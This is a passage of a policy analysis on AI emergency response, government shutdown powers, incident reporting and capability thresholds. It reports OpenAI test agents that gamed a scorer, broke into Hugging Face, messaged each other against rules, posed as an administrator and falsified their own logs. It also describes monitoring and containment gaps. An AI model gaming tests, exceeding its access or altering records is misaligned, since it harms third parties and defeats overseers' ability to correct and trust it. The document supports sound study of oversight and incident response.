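A government can forbid the developer, hosting sites and cloud companies in its territory from offering an open-weight model, but it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a better classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but it cannot be sure that anyone running those copies will install it.

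In an article carried by his office, Rep. Lieu says that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models. Shutdown powers therefore most affect companies that keep control of their models. By November, the US government could still have switched off Mythos 5 in an evening, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched it at hacking.

### Useful speed or arbitrary power?

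Supporters of the order can point out that it took effect within hours. A process that took weeks would have been useless if the bypass had given attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5. Officials may also have good reasons to keep the details of a weakness secret at first. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, and by the end Anthropic had a classifier that blocks the reported technique and was cooperating more closely with government testers. Supporters can argue that the risk of a serious attack during a delay outweighs the work lost to a mistaken shutdown.

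Critics reply that speed doesn't explain why the government singled out Fable 5. GPT-5.5 stayed available even though, according to Anthropic, it could find the same flaws. CEPA objects that officials reviewed the model before launch, then used a law designed for foreign adversaries to disable it after a corporate complaint. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the government gave its order in a private letter without detailed evidence.

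The stated reason for keeping the models offline also changed. On 12 June an official said they had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems. Two weeks later, Lutnick justified the partial return by saying appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners.

The public evidence favours the critics of this order, but that does not show that governments should have no power to withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic itself says they should be able to block unsafe models. Governments could keep most of the speed by withdrawing a model first and reviewing the evidence within days. The Kill Switch Act nearly does this, but it lets the official who issued an order hear the first appeal. An outside technical review in the same five days would be a better check, particularly if the reviewers had to say whether other available models could do the same thing.

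The June order also gave officials influence over companies that never received a letter. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for reviewing new models. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for agreeing, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that officials said had refused.

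## How would a government respond to an AI emergency?

In an AI emergency, an AI system or someone using one could cause serious harm within hours or days. Officials would have to respond with the people, powers and plans they already had. They could order a company to switch off a dangerous model only if they knew which model it was, who ran it and where its copies were, and they might know none of this at first.

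### Five parts of emergency capacity

A government must be able to detect an emergency, get reports to the right people, decide what to do, contain the harm and recover from it.

Governments depend largely on AI companies to detect an emergency. Chatham House points out that these companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. Companies therefore need to monitor internal tests as well as products, and governments need specialists who can interpret the results. A biological attack would probably show up first in hospitals and laboratories, perhaps before anyone suspected that AI was involved.

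To report an emergency, companies need a government contact who answers at any hour. Companies and officials also need to agree on severity levels in advance, so that they mean the same thing by "serious". The United States has had such a scale for cyberattacks, from 0 to 5, since 2016. Some company staff also need security clearances so that intelligence agencies can share classified information with them.

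In an emergency, someone must have the legal authority to decide how to respond. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Governments could use them to demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a company's operations and alert other countries. Chatham House also wants courts and strict transparency rules to limit these powers, which seems wise after the disputed order against Anthropic in June.

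To contain a model, responders have to stop every copy, cut its network connections and cancel any passwords or keys it has obtained. They need an up-to-date list of where the copies run, and contacts at each cloud company and data centre who can act at once.

Recovery is easier for organisations that can work without the affected system. A hospital that relies on an AI model might keep older software, a second supplier or manual procedures that staff have practised. Somebody also has to decide when it is safe to switch the system back on.

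Two studies examined readiness for an AI emergency before a limited loss of control at OpenAI in 2026 provided a real case to learn from. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) assessed how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a powerful AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) concentrated on the first threat. It called for governments and developers to agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control, which warning signs to look for and whom to tell.

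### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test with some of their safeguards switched off. They ran mainly on an internal research model and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents were after the answers to the test, but they could already produce those. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

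| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | the leaders who later handled the July fault did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | agents' activity brought down a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
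| 11–13 July | agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible |
| 19 July | an alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack | it informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | outside experts began to examine the case |

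KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion into its systems on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its tests. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

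OpenAI had missed earlier chances. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who investigated the alert on 27 June linked it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the shared service as an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. On 5 July responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. This first recovery attempt failed because OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood how important the communication between agents was. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

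Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. When it linked the intrusion to its test on 20 July, it blocked the test and cut most of the research environment's internet connections. Shutting down the research model took longer, even though OpenAI controlled its own machines and wanted to cooperate. OpenAI reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July and stopped all related training and use on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A government trying to contain a model spread across several cloud companies would have a harder job.

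Officials played a small part. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had been notified of the attack. So the FBI may have known about the break-in before OpenAI did, without knowing that OpenAI was involved.

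When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to reconstruct the attack, their safeguards blocked the work. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the company called this "a gap worth planning for", because the attacker faced no such restrictions. It used open-weight models instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders, but an organisation under attack has no time to apply. Likely responders should get this access beforehand and keep a capable model on their own machines in case the hosted one is unavailable or is causing the emergency.

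### What outside investigators could learn

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

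METR's most important finding for emergency planning is that responders can't simply trust the records of an AI agent's actions. The agents had studied how to alter their own logs because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. None seems to have seriously misled the investigation, but a model trying to avoid human oversight might alter more. Responders therefore need at least one set of records that the model can't access.

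METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it mentioned every important removal. METR admits that it was wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether the company responded well.

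According to that account, OpenAI's new rules provide for an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning and alerts staff at any hour, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff made the opposite choice on 27 June, when they let the test continue. The company is also setting out which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

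OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company improved its monitoring for these kinds of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight. The next incident may look different, so the monitor may not catch it as early.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

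California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that a hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

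Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all.

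METR's report provided evidence of deception 16 days after the hearing, since the agents had falsified records to fool a scorer. The other conditions would still have been open to dispute. But the sequence illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only an investigation can reveal. They would require companies to report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and security failures, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The requirement would also cover models that companies use only internally.

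Wider reporting takes time that a company in the middle of an emergency should spend stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report later, which seems better for emergencies than a single 15-day deadline. If OpenAI had counted from 20 July, when it connected its agents with the attack, it could have waited until 4 August to tell California. A report then would have been useful for learning lessons, but much too late to warn other possible victims.

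Once a government receives a report, someone must be able to use it. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets the state pass reports to the federal government and exempts them from public-records requests. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also receives companies' periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict sharing such assessments, although the most serious dangers would usually be a federal matter.

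The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission "without undue delay". The voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten or fifteen for other kinds of harm. These deadlines are more useful in an emergency than California's general one. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably didn't cover OpenAI's internal model, which did most of the damage. It is less clear whether the Act covered the part played in the attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general sale since 9 July.

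OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that companies log every incident in which an agent clearly defies its developers' or users' intentions, and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones. A shared log would help officials notice a pattern before it became an emergency. In this case, nobody connected three warnings that occurred at one company over six weeks.

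### What governments have planned

Governments have mostly added AI to existing plans for cyberattacks and other disasters.

| | Duty to report | Emergency arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| United States | state laws on AI developers, such as California's | a national system for responding to cyberattacks, with six severity levels |
| Britain | AI developers cooperate with AISI voluntarily | emergency regulations that can last up to 30 days |
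| EU | AI Act, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code | a 2025 blueprint for large cyber crises, which member states largely carry out |
| China | rules on cyber incidents, with one hour for operators of critical infrastructure | a national emergency plan that has mentioned AI security since 2025 |

In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell American agencies to include AI in their standards and playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. Much of that work falls to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the playbooks will not help much if CISA has too few people to follow them.

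Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 gives ministers very broad powers in an emergency, but Parliament must approve any regulations they make within seven days. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff know frontier models well. Chatham House proposes giving such institutes a formal role in crises and placing their staff close to political leaders. Ministers would then have technical advice within hours, though the institutes would have less time for research and would need secure funding.

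China's one-hour deadline is the shortest in the table, but it applies to operators who suffer a cyber incident, not specifically to developers whose models cause one. In July, it would have helped only with the affected operator's side of the problem, which Hugging Face handled well.

Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions, but were clearly weaker in emergency response, reviews after an incident, and cross-border exercises. The assessment relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so a country with good secret plans would look less prepared than it is. Even so, companies, hospitals and foreign governments cannot follow plans they have never seen.

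### What exercises can test

The US government held its first exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part in the four-hour exercise, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. They practised sharing threat information between companies and the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for such exercises. After a second exercise that year, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 with checklists for companies that want to share information about AI incidents.

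The exercise produced a playbook, but outsiders can't tell from it how the participants performed, for instance how long a warning took to reach someone who could act on it. A government could publish such measurements without revealing the scenario, then repeat the exercise a year later to see whether the times had improved.

Discussion around a table also leaves out the practical difficulties that delayed OpenAI. In a fuller exercise, a company might have to find and stop every copy of a harmless test model, with no warning to the staff on duty. A cloud company might have to isolate the machines involved at three in the morning, or a hospital might have to work for a day without its AI tools. These drills cost money and can disrupt real work, so organisations would have to start small. One simple scenario, based on the July timeline, is an ambiguous alert that arrives on a Saturday and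 was set off by a test that is important to the company.

International exercises test whether countries can agree on what has happened. Chatham House recommends joint response teams, which it compares to the medical teams that the World Health Organization convenes during outbreaks. It also wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis, since they will have little time to negotiate during one. For example, the United States had a draft of a 2016 agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before the agreement had political support.

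### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington for two days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the talks ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House then said the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Chinese one says "AI". The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November.

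US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would use their upcoming AI dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

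A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company's computers and concluded that the United States had ordered it. Through the channel, they could have quickly learned that the attack was an accident and which credentials to cancel.

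But the American official on the line would have had nothing to say until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. Even then, the official would have depended on OpenAI to tell the government, which the law probably didn't require. The Chinese side would also have had to believe an explanation that a guilty government might also invent. Regular contact between technical staff before a crisis may therefore matter as much as the line itself, because the staff would know each other, use the same terms and have some idea of what evidence the other side could provide.

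American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. Staffing the new channel with permanent officials would give it a better chance of lasting. According to a September article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue. The article also cites the OpenAI incident as a reason sustained communication has become more important.

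### Are plans for unprecedented events guesswork?

Critics of emergency planning for AI can argue that nobody knows what the next emergency will look like, so a detailed plan will probably describe the wrong one. The July incident partly supports them. OpenAI had a plan for AI safety incidents and security staff who knew how to respond to a break-in, but it concluded afterwards that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. On 5 July, responders repaired a damaged service competently but missed the larger problem. A wrong plan can do harm if it makes people confident that they understand what they are seeing.

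Planning also costs money that could go to hospitals or ordinary cyber defence. A government that drafts emergency powers for imagined disasters may later use them for something else, and courts and fixed time limits only reduce that danger.

The usual reply is that most emergency capacity is useful even if the forecast is wrong. Wasil and colleagues borrow their approach from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing exactly what the next threat will be or when it will come. Offline backups help against any large cyberattack, whether people or an AI carry it out. Disease surveillance, spare hospital beds and stocks of protective equipment help in any serious outbreak, including a natural one.

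Hugging Face's response is good evidence for this reply. Its staff did not know who was behind the attack, which model powered it, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. They still detected the intrusion, stopped it and replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI, which had far more information about the model, took longer to notice.

A general cyber plan doesn't cover how to find every copy of a model, who may stop an important training run, or how to read records the model may have altered. It also doesn't give verified defenders access to an AI system that will help them. Filling these gaps would take few additions, all cheap compared with hospital beds or a national backup system, and OpenAI or Hugging Face needed nearly all of them in July. A government with little money could begin with the general capacities, add this short list for AI, and leave detailed scenarios to exercises,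 where a wrong guess does little harm.

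## What should start a temporary measure, and what should end it?

In June 2026, OpenAI staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. A rule made in advance could have taken that decision away from people who had a test to finish. Any temporary measure needs a trigger to start it and an exit condition to end it. The trigger can be a measured ability, an observed incident or a forecast, and each is prone to different errors.

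### Measurements, incidents and forecasts

A capability threshold uses a measured ability as the trigger. Developers know in advance what will count, and outsiders can repeat the test. But the result often comes late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. People can also measure the wrong thing. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it.

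An incident is harder to dispute than a threshold. In 2026 incidents seem to have stopped more work than thresholds did: OpenAI shut down a family of research models after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic paused some training after its models got into real systems. But by the time an incident triggers a pause, the harm has already happened, and outsiders depend on the company to disclose it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In late May they began posing as an administrator. The public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months.

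A forecast can start a measure before anyone is hurt, but it may be badly wrong, and nobody can check it at the time. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about two times. Several forecasters then brought their dates forward. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, predicted a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Others remained sceptical. A government that used expert forecasts as its trigger would have got different answers depending on whom it asked and in which month.

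### What companies have promised to do

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to precautions. Ideally, once a model reaches a certain level of danger, the framework requires the company to have matching safeguards or, if it can't, to stop developing or deploying the model until those safeguards are in place.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked how far twelve companies had committed to this. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The researchers scored every company on every criterion and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

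Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was not due to unsolved research problems.

The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discussed halting development, and that it was unclear who could make or veto the decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider therefore could not predict when a company would stop, or show afterwards that it should have stopped. Some companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which would let the whole industry relax its standards together.

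The study scored documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its score. The researchers focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, and scoring required judgement. Still, vague wording matters more now that the law refers to these documents. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague.

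Anthropic has since loosened its own commitment. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place or interim measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The rewritten policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

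Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic promises to follow the policy's recommendations where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that the company had always been able to revise them.

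The argument about competitors applies mainly to misuse. A company that halts its own dangerous experiment removes the risk from that experiment, whatever its rivals do.

### Anthropic reaches a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met one of its most important thresholds, for AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research. Its policy allows two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

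- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. At double the rate, the improvement would be 9 × 9 = 81 times a year.

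This threshold is higher than it sounds. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27 times for the combined gain to reach 81 times, which means doing three ordinary years of work on methods in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out faster as research accelerates. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. These rough figures suggest that AI must already be speeding up researchers several times over when the threshold is reached. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that earlier thresholds with milder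 precautions might be sensible.

The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of its report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

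METR's larger assessment took eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability.

| What METR estimated | Result |
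|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, so its measurement could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

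Anthropic's filings to investors, made as it prepared to sell shares, show how its position changed. On 2 November, it said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November, it published a safety report on Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible, because the first was about a single model and the second was about where the research was heading.

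The words "or expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast when its measurements were ambiguous, which is sensible given how late the measurements arrive. But this also means outsiders can't check the decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that it had removed forecasts, among other material, from METR's report.

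Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company must keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people and from models. It must also test its models' behaviour systematically, become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish reports that at least one independent expert reviews. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, could use their models to cause a catastrophe.

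None of this requires Anthropic to slow down. It said it was still "evaluating the implications", and by early December it does not appear to have announced any slowdown as a result. It had not changed the policy either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version of the filing as saying that the company will not pace the frontier alone, and that its business depends on using AI to build better AI. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on such self-improvement but rejected a pause. The threshold therefore served as a warning and a reason for more monitoring, but Anthropic had not promised that crossing it would stop anything.

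### Can one number set the limit?

If companies can't agree on when a threshold has been met, a simpler measure might help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should track how well their models do this, which perplexity measures. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called at the end of the month for laboratories to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

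Perplexity measures how surprised a model is, on average, by the text it reads. (More precisely, the model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For N tokens, if the model gave each one that actually came next a probability p, then:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Take two models and a text with two words left to predict:

- Model A gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4.
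- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. Its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

Model A's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words each time, and Model B's to a choice between two. A lower number is better. Two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and count in the same units.

Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory could cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached the milestone set for that limit. Agreeing on the milestones will probably be harder than agreeing on the loss limits, since no comparable number measures how well people understand a model.

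Developers can measure perplexity during pre-training, long before release. It also reflects improvements from better methods, which a cap on computing power misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. The employee's reason was that more efficient methods seemed to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. OpenAI also published its own loss figures back to GPT-3.5, even though this lets competitors see where it stands.

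Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Models learn to solve scientific problems and write code during that stage. Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

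Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If frontier models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially once a cap made later training the main way to improve. Companies would then spend more on later training, as Kaplan predicts, and the cap would slow them by less than half.

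That would still be a considerable slowdown, so perplexity could still be useful despite the objection, but it would be a poor trigger on its own. A limit that also included scores on difficult tasks would be harder to evade, but it would bring back arguments about which tests to use. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures, so the two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

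### How an exit condition can fail

Deciding what should end a measure is easy to postpone until people know more. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke suggests judging an exit condition by whether it tracks the real risk, whether everyone can verify it, whether it leaves countries enough control over their own affairs, and whether it has worked before.

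| Exit condition | How it can end a measure too early | How it can keep one going too long |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | the date comes before defenders are ready | governments renew the measure out of habit |
| Proof of safeguards | testers miss an attack that others find | nobody can meet the standard |
| Defensive readiness | organisations meet the target only on paper | new flaws appear faster than people repair old ones |
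| A rival's release | the rival's model is weaker than it looks | rivals wait too, or keep their models secret |

**A fixed date** is the easiest condition to verify, but it isn't necessarily connected to the risk. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the wait to prepare, then expand faster than before. Lobbyists also know when to apply pressure. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, came within a month of expiring before the two countries extended it for five years. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, although both countries still have the weapons.

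**Proof of safeguards** is an exit condition tied more closely to the danger. Finke describes a test in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers past an AI system's defences, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A restriction lifted after the first result would have ended too soon. Requiring mathematical proof that a system is safe would be the opposite mistake. Some researchers are working towards such proof, but many developers consider it unachievable, so requiring it might turn a temporary measure into a ban.

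**Defensive readiness** suits measures against misuse because it tests directly whether the delay has achieved its purpose. But if a delay ended only when maintainers had patched every serious flaw that Anthropic reported, it might never end, because the backlog tripled between May and November 2026. If it ended when they had patched a certain share of those flaws, Anthropic could end it sooner by reporting fewer. It might be better to end the delay once operators of critical systems have installed a specified set of patches or disconnected the machines they cannot patch.

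Finke also considers asking a council of experts whether the risk has fallen enough. The council would have to weigh mass unemployment against a rogue AI, for example, and governments might weigh them differently. A measure could instead end after a period without AI incidents. But the absence of incidents under a restriction is weak evidence of what would happen without it, and anyone who wanted the restriction to continue could cause an incident on purpose. With a strict definition, such a period might never come, since one database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025.

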